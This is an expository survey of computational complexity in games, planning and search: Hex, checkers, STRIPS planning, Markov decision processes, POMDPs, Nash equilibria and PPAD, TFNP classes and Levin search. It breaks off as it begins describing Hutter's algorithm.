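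*On the Complexity of Connection Games* (Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine, 2016) calls this an ultra-weak solution because it settles who wins without supplying a strategy. It does not identify a winning first move, and some openings, such as the sharp corner of the board, lose. Working backwards from finished games would supply a strategy, but the cells of the usual 11×11 board can be red, blue or empty in about 5 × 10⁵⁷ ways. Using many shortcuts, researchers found an explicit strategy for the 7×7 board in 2002, solved 8×8 in 2009, and had solved 9×9 by 2016.

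In the middle of a game of Hex, either player may be winning. Reisch (1981), in *Hex ist PSPACE-vollständig*, proved that deciding which player is winning is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = PSPACE, and therefore P = NP. Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan had already proved the same for Hex on arbitrary networks in *A Combinatorial Problem Which Is Complete in Polynomial Space* (1976). The reductions start from a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. They turn the formula into a position where a player can force a winning chain exactly when she can force the formula to be true.

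Small changes to the problem make it easier. If the players claim the links of a network instead of its points, a fast algorithm finds the winning moves. Bonnet and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where c does not grow with k, whether a player can win within k moves on a Hex board. Reisch's theorem concerns arbitrary positions, so it doesn't settle how hard perfect play is from the empty board.

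### Checkers

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Their computation had run almost continuously since 1989, usually on dozens of computers and at times on more than 200.

The researchers used one set of programs to work backwards from finished games until they had the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. Another set searched forwards from the opening position until it reached positions in this database. To prove that White can at least draw, the researchers needed only one good move for White in each position, and every reply by Black. The same applies to Black with the colours exchanged. This let them skip most positions. The project took about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions in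 the game.

The result includes a way to avoid losing from the opening position, but not the best move in every position. A player who follows it may miss a win after an opponent's mistake.

### Classical planning

A planner with no opponent and no uncertainty might seem to have a much easier task. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a simple version of this problem, based on a language that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had designed for an early planning system. It has four parts:

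- a finite set of conditions, each of which is true or false, so that a state is a list of the true ones;
- a set of operators, each with preconditions that must hold before the planner can use it and postconditions that it makes true or false;
- an initial state;
- a set of goals, which are conditions that the plan has to make true or false.

The Tower of Hanoi fits this format. The task is to move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. For 64 discs there are 192 conditions, such as "disc 5 is on peg A", and 384 operators, such as "move disc 5 from A to B". This operator requires disc 5 to be on A and no smaller disc to be on A or B.

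Before the largest disc can move, all the others have to be on the third peg, and afterwards they have to move again to go on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

For 64 discs this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, which would take about 585 years at a billion moves a second.

The plan is nevertheless easy to describe. If 2 divides k exactly j times, then move k is a move of disc j + 1, counting from the smallest, and an equally simple rule gives the direction. These rules let an agent work out the trillionth move without working out the ones before it. In Boolos's example, second-order logic reduced an impossibly long proof to a page. Better notation similarly shortens the written Hanoi plan, but it doesn't reduce the number of moves the agent has to make.

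Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. With n true-or-false conditions there are 2ⁿ states. A plan of 2ⁿ or more steps must visit some state twice, and the planner can cut out the loop, so if any plan exists, one exists with fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check for a plan of N steps from one state to another, an algorithm tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half in the same way, reusing its memory. The halving goes only about n levels deep, so polynomial memory is enough, though the running time is enormous.

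For the other direction, Bylander translates a Turing machine that uses polynomial memory into a planning problem. The conditions record the symbol in each tape square, the head's position and the machine's internal state, and the operators represent the machine's rules. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input.

The problem stays PSPACE-complete if each operator has at most two preconditions, both positive, and two postconditions. If operators can only make conditions true, no useful plan is longer than the number of conditions, and the problem becomes NP-complete. If operators have no preconditions, it can be solved in polynomial time, though finding the shortest plan is still NP-complete if operators can have two postconditions.

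Finding the best plan can also be much harder than finding some plan. For example, a robot that has to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time, can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding a plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard, but an agent that can tolerate some unnecessary moves can use the simple method instead.

Bylander argues that intractable theories cannot explain intelligence, because no creature has time for intractable computations. This holds for theories on which creatures solve every instance of a hard problem, but the argument is weaker if they solve just the instances they usually meet. Bylander cites work showing that, under certain assumptions about how planning problems arise, most of them can be solved efficiently.

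### The Bellman equation and value iteration

When the results of actions are uncertain, a fixed list of steps is no longer enough, and the agent needs a policy. In a Markov decision process, let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let V\*(s) be the highest expected total reward obtainable from s, with discount factor γ. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the values of different states:

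V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best an agent can do from s is to take the action with the best combination of immediate reward and discounted value afterwards.

If there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Choosing a maximising action in each state then gives an optimal stationary policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. This policy is at least as good as any other from every starting state, including policies that use the past or choose actions at random. But with infinitely many actions there may be no maximum, and with a deadline the best action can depend on how much time is left.

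Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a guess, such as 0 for every state, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one round, so every starting guess converges to V\*.

Take a factory machine that is either fresh or worn, with γ = 0.9. Running a fresh machine for a day earns 10 and leaves it worn with probability 1/2. Running a worn machine earns 6 and leaves it worn. Repairing a worn machine takes a day, earns nothing and makes it fresh. (Repairing a fresh machine is never worthwhile.)

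| Round | Fresh: run | Worn: run | Worn: repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 17.20 | 11.40 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 22.87 | 16.26 | 15.48 |
| 4 | 27.61 | 20.63 | 20.58 |
| 5 | 31.71 | 24.57 | 24.85 |
| limit | 68.97 | 61.86 | 62.07 |

In round 2, for example, running a fresh machine is worth 10 + 0.9 · (½ · 10 + ½ · 6) = 17.2. Round h gives the best value for a factory that will close in h days. With four days or fewer left, the manager should run a worn machine, and with five or more she should repair it. The policy is right from the fifth round on, although the values in that round are still less than half their limits. It takes 63 rounds to guarantee that the values are within 0.1 of those limits.

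With n states and k actions, each round takes about k · n² multiplications. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds an exactly optimal policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is also among the hardest in P, so using many processors at once probably cannot speed it up greatly, although it can when each action has only one possible result.

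### Why many variables make planning hard

These algorithms are fast relative to the number of states, but people usually describe a problem by its variables. A factory with 30 machines of this kind has 2³⁰, or about a billion, states, and one with 60 has about 10¹⁸, too many to store even one value for each. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) concluded in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that Markov decision processes can be solved efficiently in theory, but that large ones need better practical algorithms.

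*Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that, for sufficiently compact descriptions and long horizons, no algorithm that works directly on the short description can run in polynomial time. This does not depend on P ≠ NP. The problem is at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, including some of the artificial problems that Hartmanis and Stearns constructed, so their method also applies to a problem that people want to solve.

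Some large problems do separate into small ones. If each of the 30 machines has its own repair crew, the manager can solve the two-state problem above once for each machine. If all the machines share one crew, repairing one machine means leaving another worn, and she has to consider them together.

### Acting without seeing the state

Often the agent cannot see the state and has to infer it from signals. For example, a manager might see only the quality of the parts a machine produces. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that computing how well an agent can do in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

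Consider an agent who receives no signals, and a formula with n variables and m clauses of three literals each. Chance picks one clause and hides it from the agent. She then sets the variables one by one and receives a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true at the end. The state has to record only the clause, the next variable and whether the clause is true yet, so about 2mn states are enough.

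If the agent could see the clause, she would make one of its literals true. Since she cannot, her plan is a single assignment for all the clauses. Her expected reward is the fraction of clauses that this assignment satisfies, which can be 1 only if the formula is satisfiable. Planning without signals is therefore NP-hard, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that it is NP-complete.

The problem goes from NP to PSPACE when chance sets every second variable and the agent sees those values. To be certain of the reward, she needs replies that make every clause true whatever values chance chooses. This is the formula game again, with chance as the opponent. An algorithm can solve any such POMDP with polynomial memory by working through the possible histories one at a time. The policy itself may be too long to store, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited preparation,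 an agent with polynomial time and memory for each decision most likely cannot follow an optimal policy in every such problem.

The hidden-clause problem also shows how hard approximation can be. If the three literals of every clause involve different variables, random values satisfy each clause with probability 7/8, so an agent gets 7/8 of the maximum without any planning. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed amount more than 7/8 is NP-hard, even for satisfiable formulas.

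### Undecidable planning problems

With no limit on the length of the plan, no algorithm can decide whether a POMDP has a plan that succeeds with probability above one half. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this and similar results in 1999. Their proofs build on a theorem about probabilistic finite automata, machines with finite memory that read a string of symbols and can toss coins. Such an automaton is a planning problem without signals, in which the symbols are the actions and the string is the plan. Rote explains two proofs of the theorem in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (2024). Condon and Richard Lipton's proof uses counter machines, which have a finite table of rules and two counters that can hold any whole number. Counter machines are as powerful as Turing machines, so no algorithm can decide whether a given one halts.

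Condon and Lipton construct an automaton that accepts a string if the string is a complete record of a halting run. Each counter value appears in the record as that many symbols in a row. An automaton can easily check that the record begins and ends correctly and that the rules permit each step. But it cannot store an arbitrarily large counter value to compare it with the next one.

Coins solve this problem. To compare two rows of i and j symbols, the automaton runs a contest between two players:

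- The first player wins if 2i tosses all land heads, or if another 2j tosses do.
- The second player has two attempts at getting heads on all of i + j tosses.

The automaton only has to remember which sequences of tosses have included a tail. Ignoring the rare cases where both attempts succeed, the players' chances of winning a contest are 4⁻ⁱ + 4⁻ʲ and 2 · 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾. These are equal when i = j. Otherwise the first is at least 1.25 times the second, and using more tosses per symbol increases this ratio. Since almost every contest ends without a winner, the plan has to repeat the whole record many times.

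Some plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99 if the counter machine halts, and every plan fails with probability at least 0.99 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could even roughly estimate the best success probability would therefore solve the halting problem. Planning can be undecidable even for a small, fixed automaton. Rote gives one with 11 states and 53 symbols for which no algorithm can decide, given the starting probabilities, whether some string is accepted with probability above 1/4.

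Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards more than H steps ahead can add at most γᴴ times the largest possible total. An algorithm can therefore ignore them and work through all histories of length H. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that it is still undecidable whether the best discounted value exceeds a given threshold. An optimal policy exists in this case, and an algorithm can calculate its value to any number of decimal places. But if the value equals the threshold, no number of decimal places will establish that.

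### Sparse sampling

An agent that only has to choose its next action does not need a policy for every state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, use this to remove the number of states from the cost altogether. They assume that the agent sees the current state and has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a random next state. The algorithm has four steps:

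1. For each of the k actions, draw C next states from the simulator.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue to depth H. Give the states at the bottom the value 0.
3. Working back up, value each action at its reward plus γ times the average value of its C next states, and value each state at its best action.
4. Take the best action in the current state, and start again from the state that follows.

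Kearns and colleagues run value iteration on a small random sample of possible futures. The sample may miss almost all of the states that could come next, but the Bellman equation uses only their average value. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy of that average depends on the size of the sample and hardly on the size of the population. They show that the computed values can come within any chosen distance of the optimum, even with infinitely many states.

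The computation takes on the order of (kC)ᴴ steps, which is exponential in the horizon. With 4 actions, 10 samples of each and a depth of 10, the tree has 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, leaves. At a billion simulated steps a second, one decision would take about four months. With γ = 0.9, a depth of 10 also leaves out up to 35% of the possible total reward.

The settings that the theorem requires are far larger. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step and total at most 10, and the agent wants to come within 1 of the best total. The formulas in the paper then give a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples for each action, so the tree has about 10⁹⁰⁰ leaves. The theorem is important because its bound does not depend on the number of states, but nobody could run the algorithm with these settings. Practical tree-search programs build much smaller trees and concentrate on promising actions, usually without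 such a guarantee.

Kearns and colleagues also prove that some exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions. In a problem like a combination lock, where the only reward comes after one particular sequence of H actions, an agent with only a simulator has to try about kᴴ sequences to find it. Their algorithm needs more simulator calls than this because it draws C samples of every action at every level, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could get closer to the lower bound.

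An agent can also reduce the computation by settling for the best policy in a restricted class. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, show that even in an infinitely large POMDP, a finite amount of simulated data is enough to choose a nearly best policy from such a class, because the same data can be used to evaluate every policy in it. Choosing the policy may still take too long. In the hidden-clause problem, one sample of clauses, proportional in size to n, is enough to estimate the success rate of each of the 2ⁿ plans without signals, but finding the plan with the highest rate is still NP-hard.

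## Equilibria and other solutions guaranteed by a theorem

When several agents act at once, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has one. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one, even for two players.

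### A game solved by hand

Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can wait or go. Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, use a game with these payoffs (the first driver's comes first):

| | Second driver waits | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver waits | 2, 2 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If one driver goes and the other waits, neither gains by changing. The one who goes would drop from 4 to 2, and the one who waits would drop from 2 to 1. Either driver can be the one who goes, so there are two equilibria.

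In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Suppose the second driver goes with probability q. The first driver gets 2 by waiting and, on average, 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q by going. These payoffs are equal when q = 2/3, and then she cannot do better by changing her choice. If she also goes with probability 2/3, the second driver cannot do better either.

A strategy is mixed if the player chooses at random and pure otherwise. Some games have only mixed equilibria. For example, suppose two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability one half.

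### Nash's proof

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof uses a rule that adjusts all the players' strategies at once. For each pure strategy j of a player, let gⱼ be the amount by which j would beat her current average payoff, or 0 if it would not. The rule changes the probability xⱼ of playing j to

(xⱼ + gⱼ) / (1 + Σ g),

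where the sum runs over all her pure strategies. If both drivers go with probability 1/2, going is worth 2.5 and the average payoff is 2.25. The rule therefore raises the probability of going to 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

At an equilibrium every gⱼ is 0, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule leaves everyone's strategies unchanged. Each player plays, with positive probability, at least one pure strategy that does no better than her average, so its gⱼ is 0. If any of her other pure strategies had a positive gⱼ, the denominator would exceed 1 and the rule would lower the probability of the first strategy. So no player has a pure strategy that beats her average, and the players' strategies form an equilibrium.

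It remains to show that the rule leaves some set of strategies unchanged, which Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees. The theorem states that any continuous map from a solid shape such as a cube to itself leaves at least one point in place. The possible mixed strategies form such a shape, and Nash's rule is continuous.

The theorem does not give the location of the fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not lead there. In the coin game, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the first player starts at 50% heads and the second at 60%. After two rounds they are at about 64% and 50%, farther from the equilibrium than they started. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, note that any algorithm that treats Brouwer's map as a black box, only evaluating it at points, needs exponential time in the worst case.

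Linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time if there are two players and one's gain is always the other's loss. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational. Nash gives a three-player poker game with a single equilibrium, in which one of the probabilities is (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. For such games the task is to find an ε-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. An ε-equilibrium may be far from any exact equilibrium.

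### Why NP-hardness is the wrong measure

In a total search problem, every instance has a solution and solutions are easy to check. Complexity theorists call the class of these problems TFNP. It includes finding an equilibrium and finding the prime factors of a number.

Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that no problem in TFNP is NP-hard unless NP = coNP. The lecture slides for the University of Oxford's *Computational Complexity* (2022) give the proof. Suppose satisfiability reduced to finding an equilibrium. One fast program would turn any formula into a game, and another would turn any equilibrium of that game into a satisfying assignment or the answer "unsatisfiable". Every game has an equilibrium, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, namely an equilibrium that the second program turns into "unsatisfiable". Anyone could check it by running both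 programs. Recognising unsatisfiable formulas would therefore be in NP, and NP would equal coNP.

The argument fails when a solution may not exist. For example, deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a given strategy is NP-hard, according to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023).

TFNP probably has no hardest problem of its own either. No algorithm can tell from a solution-checking program whether every instance has a solution, which makes it difficult to reduce all TFNP problems to a single one. *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs* (Papadimitriou, 1994) instead grouped the problems by the argument that proves a solution exists.

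In one of his examples, if you have played an odd number of chess games in your life, then someone else has too, because adding up everyone's totals counts each game twice. To find such a person, you can have every player pair up their games, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which leaves your last game unpaired. You visit your opponent from that game, then the opponent she played in the game she paired with it, and so on. The trail can end only at another player with an odd total, but it may pass through every game ever played.

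### The end-of-line problem

PPAD, the class that contains the equilibrium problem, is based on a similar argument with directed lines. An instance of its end-of-line problem consists of two small programs that each take a string of n bits. One proposes the next string and the other proposes the previous string. A link runs from u to v if the first program maps u to v and the second maps v to u. Each string therefore has at most one link in and one link out. The string of zeros has a link out but none in. The task is to find any other string with exactly one link.

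With three digits there are eight strings, and the links might be:

- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110
- 010 → 111
- 001 → 100 → 001

The correct answers are 110, 010 and 111. The third row is a loop, so it has no ends. One can find an answer by following the line from 000, but if the strings have 100 digits, the line may pass through 10³⁰ of them, even though the programs that describe it are short. Papadimitriou showed that finding the end of the line that starts at 000 is much harder, as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

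PPAD consists of all total search problems that reduce to this one, including finding an approximate fixed point of a map from a triangle to itself. The reduction divides the triangle into tiny triangles and colours each corner 0, 1 or 2 according to the direction in which the map moves it. A tiny triangle with all three colours has corners that move in conflicting directions, so its points hardly move. The reduction then treats each tiny triangle as a room and each edge between a 0 and a 1 as a door. A room with all three colours has one door, and every other room has two or none. With a suitable colouring of the boundary, exactly one door leads in from outside, and someone who enters by it and keeps going through new doors must end in a three-coloured room.

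### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm that finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by following a line. Savani and von Stengel describe a simplified version for games like the one at the bridge, where both players have the same options. It looks for a mixed strategy that is a best reply to itself, which requires every pure strategy to be either unused or a best reply. The algorithm starts from an artificial point where no strategy is in use, and it suspends the requirement for one strategy, such as waiting:

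1. Let both drivers always wait. Waiting is in use but is not a best reply, since going pays 4.
2. Raise the probability of going, which remains a best reply, until waiting also becomes one. This happens at 2/3, the mixed equilibrium.

Larger games take more steps, but each step has only one continuation, so the line can't branch or return to an earlier point. Savani and von Stengel (2004) point out in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game* that this proves, without Brouwer's theorem, that an equilibrium exists, and it places the two-player problem in PPAD.

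The algorithm appears to be fast in practice, but Savani and von Stengel constructed games with d strategies per player where the line is exponentially long. Even with the best choice of which strategy to suspend, the number of steps grows like 1.618^(3d/4), which is about 10³¹ for d = 200, ignoring a constant factor. Another method solves these games immediately, by guessing that both players use all their strategies and solving the resulting linear equations. Savani and von Stengel therefore also constructed games in which trying one combination of strategies after another in this way takes exponential time on average.

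### Turning a line into a game

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game is PPAD-complete, so any end-of-line problem reduces to it. Papadimitriou had already shown how to turn a line into a map from a cube to itself. The line becomes a thin tube through the cube, and the map has fixed points only near the ends that count as solutions. Daskalakis and colleagues then showed how to turn the map into a game.

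The game uses many players with two strategies each, 0 and 1, and a player's probability of choosing 1 represents a number. Small groups of players do arithmetic on these numbers. For example, suppose X plays 1 with probability x, Z plays 1 with probability z, and we want z to equal x. Add a player W who earns x on average by playing 1 and z by playing 0, and let Z earn 1 for matching W. If z were less than x, W would always play 1, so Z would too, and z would be 1, which is not less than x. If z were more than x, both would always play 0, and z would be 0, which is not more than x. So z = x in every equilibrium.

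Other payoffs for W make z equal half of x or the sum of two players' numbers, capped at 1. Daskalakis and colleagues combine such groups into a game that computes where the map sends a point. Three players represent the point's coordinates, and their payoffs ensure that they are in equilibrium only if the map barely moves the point.

No group of players can reliably compare two numbers when they are equal, so Daskalakis and colleagues compute the map at many points close together and average the results. In the last step, they divide the players into three sets so that no player affects another in the same set. A new player then acts for each set, and an extra coin-matching game makes each new player divide its probability roughly equally among the players it represents.

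The researchers had expected equilibria to be easier to find in two-player games, because these games always have an equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete too.

A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD, including finding fixed points of Brouwer maps. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, and one exists if P = NP, but there is also evidence against one from cryptography. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Nir Bitansky and colleagues that bases the hardness of PPAD on the common assumptions that noisy linear equations are hard to solve and that repeated squaring has no shortcut.

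### Approximate equilibria

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player might accept a loss of ε = 0.01. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with N strategies per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² of them. Their proof starts from an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem, and draws that many strategies at random from each player's mix. As in sparse sampling, the samples give almost the same average payoffs as the full mixes, so some pair of samples must form an ε-equilibrium. Their algorithm finds one by trying every pair of samples of that size, which takes N^O((log N)/ε²) steps.

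For fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, but the search can still be enormous. With 1,000 strategies and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, each player's sample has about 690 strategies, which gives about 10²⁰⁷⁰ possible samples per player. There are only about 10⁶⁰² ways to choose which strategies each player uses in an exact equilibrium, and linear programming can check each one. The algorithm of Lipton and his colleagues is faster than this exact search only for much larger games.

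Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that no algorithm finds ε-equilibria in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε unless PPAD problems are easy. This left open the case of a fixed ε. Aviad Rubinstein proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) that for some fixed ε, finding an ε-equilibrium takes at least N^((log N)^(1−o(1))) steps, which nearly matches the algorithm. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extended the match to values of ε that shrink as N grows, using a further conjecture. GPT-5.6 produced its proofs, and Golowich described his own role as "cheerleader" and "cleaner".

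Both lower bounds assume that end-of-line problems need almost fully exponential time. Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), already called the plausibility of this assumption far from clear, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a further reason to doubt it. An end-of-line problem can be written as a formula about as long as its two programs, so a faster algorithm for satisfiability also gives a faster algorithm for end-of-line problems. If satisfiability takes only 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c below 1, Rubinstein's assumption is false, but if the saving is only a logarithmic factor in the exponent, the assumption may still hold.

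### Equilibrium as a prediction

Economists use Nash equilibria to predict what people and firms will do. Daskalakis and colleagues object that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market". The players together are a kind of computer, so if no computer can find equilibria efficiently, then in some games the players would take too long to reach one.

One reply is to predict a different kind of equilibrium. Suppose a traffic light at the bridge signals one driver to go and the other to wait, favouring each driver equally often. Neither gains by disobeying, and each gets 3 on average, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. In 1974 Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which nobody gains by departing from what they are told to do. The conditions for this are linear in the probabilities, so linear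 programming finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Players can also approach the set of correlated equilibria without a traffic light, by repeatedly shifting towards strategies they regret not having used. But a game may have many correlated equilibria, which makes the prediction less precise.

Another reply is that the games people play may be easy to solve. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed that a large two-player game with independent random payoffs usually has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two strategies, and that a computer can find it quickly. But Chen, Deng and Teng showed that small random changes to the payoffs of a hard game are not enough to make it easy, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Real games are neither fully random nor worst cases, and the three acknowledge that their result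 doesn't necessarily make real games hard in practice.

The objection also concerns only how players reach an equilibrium. Once they are in one, perhaps through custom, each player can check that no other strategy would give them a better outcome, so the equilibrium can last even if nobody could have calculated it.

### Existence principles and proof systems

Most known total search problems fall into a few classes, each based on a simple principle about finite graphs. Many of these classes also correspond to a proof system. *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (2024) explains that a problem belongs to such a class exactly when the corresponding proof system has a small proof that the problem always has a solution.

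| Class | Existence principle | Proof system |
|---|---|---|
| PLS | a directed graph without cycles has a node with no link out | Resolution |
| PPA | if one node has an odd number of links, so does another | Nullstellensatz, modulo 2 |
| PPAD | if one node has unequal numbers of links in and out, so does another | Nullstellensatz, with coefficients written in unary |
| PPP | if there are more pigeons than holes, two share a hole | no standard system known in 2024 |

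In a PLS (polynomial local search) problem, each solution has a value to be minimized, and the task is to find a solution that no small change improves, such as a salesman's tour that can't be shortened by rearranging a few stops. Each improvement lowers the value, so the search can't return to an earlier solution and must end, though possibly after exponentially many steps.

Any assignment to the variables of an unsatisfiable set of clauses makes at least one clause false, and finding such a clause is a total search problem. A Resolution refutation provides a path to one, which is the same path the Prover follows in the Atserias–Müller game. It starts at the empty clause and goes back through premises that are false under the assignment. The path can't return to an earlier clause, so it ends at one of the original clauses.

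In the 11-step refutation for three pigeons and two holes, suppose pigeons a and c are in hole 1 and b is in hole 2. The empty clause comes from "c1" and "not c1", and "not c1" is false. "Not c1" comes from "a1" and "not a1 or not c1". The latter is an original clause, and it is false because a and c share hole 1.

Like the Prover, the searcher can forget every variable outside the current clause, so a narrow refutation gives a local search that looks at few variables at a time. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that the converse also holds, so the width needed to refute a formula equals, up to a constant factor, the number of variables that a reduction to local search must look at.

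Because of this correspondence, results about proofs can settle questions about search. *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (Göös, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) showed that another proof system cannot efficiently imitate Resolution if its coefficients are written in unary. It also showed that local search does not reduce to pigeonhole problems if the programs that define the graphs are black boxes. With earlier work, this determined how all the classes from the 1990s are related in the black-box setting. These results leave open whether an algorithm that reads the programs could do better.

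A reduction computed by an ordinary program can't be checked by looking at a few variables, so Fleming and colleagues require an Extended Frege proof that it is correct. With this requirement, reductions to local search give a proof system equivalent to one that uses Resolution refutations too long to write down. In that system, a short program describes the refutation, and an Extended Frege proof shows that the description is correct.

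Fleming and colleagues also obtain this system from an easy search problem. Given a formula, an assignment and an alleged refutation in the system, the task is to find either a false clause or a mistake in the refutation. Reading through the input solves this in polynomial time, whereas most theorists believe that local search has no polynomial-time algorithm.

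## Universal search procedures and agents built on them

Nobody knows the fastest way to factor a number, satisfy a formula or find an equilibrium, but one short algorithm can solve all such problems as fast as the best possible program for each, up to a constant factor. It does this by running every program in parallel. Leonid Levin published the algorithm in 1973, in the paper where he discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook.

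### Levin search

Levin search works on problems whose solutions are easy to check. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes them as inversion problems, where the task is to find some y with g(y) = x, given x and an easily computed function g. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers.

Levin search runs programs written as strings of binary digits. It gives a program of l bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so a 3-bit program gets one step in eight and a 10-bit program gets about one in a thousand. The shares of all programs add up to at most 1 because no program in the language is the beginning of another. The search checks every output and stops at the first correct solution.

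Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that an ordinary computer can run in rounds:

1. Start with a budget of T = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of at most log₂ T bits for T · 2⁻ˡ steps, and check any output.
3. If no output is a solution, double T and repeat step 2.

Suppose a program p of l bits finds a solution in t steps, including the check. With true parallel shares, p has had its t steps once the whole search has taken 2ˡ · t, so the search takes at most

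2ˡ · t steps.

In the version with rounds, p succeeds in the first round where T is at least 2ˡ · t. Since T doubles each round, it is then less than 2 · 2ˡ · t, and all the rounds together take fewer than 2T steps. Working in rounds therefore lengthens the search by at most a further factor of 4.

The bound holds for every program p, including those nobody has discovered, and the factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem. If some program factors n-digit numbers in n³ steps, Levin search factors them in a constant times n³ steps. If P = NP, Levin search finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. On an unsatisfiable formula it runs forever, because no output passes the check.

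Levin search also finds Resolution refutations as fast as any other algorithm, up to a constant factor. But by the Atserias–Müller theorem, no algorithm, including Levin search, can always find them in time polynomial in the size of the formula and its shortest refutation unless P = NP.

The constant factor is enormous. For a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a 12-letter word, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the program takes one second, the bound on the search time is about 4 × 10²² years.

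Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a searcher could reduce this factor by reusing solutions to earlier problems, which Chedid likens to the way people draw on old problems to solve new ones. A program that refers to a stored routine is shorter than one that spells it out, and every bit saved halves the factor. Replacing a 60-bit routine with a 5-bit reference divides the bound by 2⁵⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁶. But the shares must still add up to at most 1, so giving some routines short codes means giving others longer ones.

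### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search is of little use when checking a solution takes as long as finding one. Hutter's example is multiplying two n×n matrices. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps and a faster one takes about n^2.81, and he knew of no quicker way to check a product. His own algorithm relies on proofs instead of checks. It takes an input x and a program or other specification p\* of the function to compute, and runs three processes side by side:

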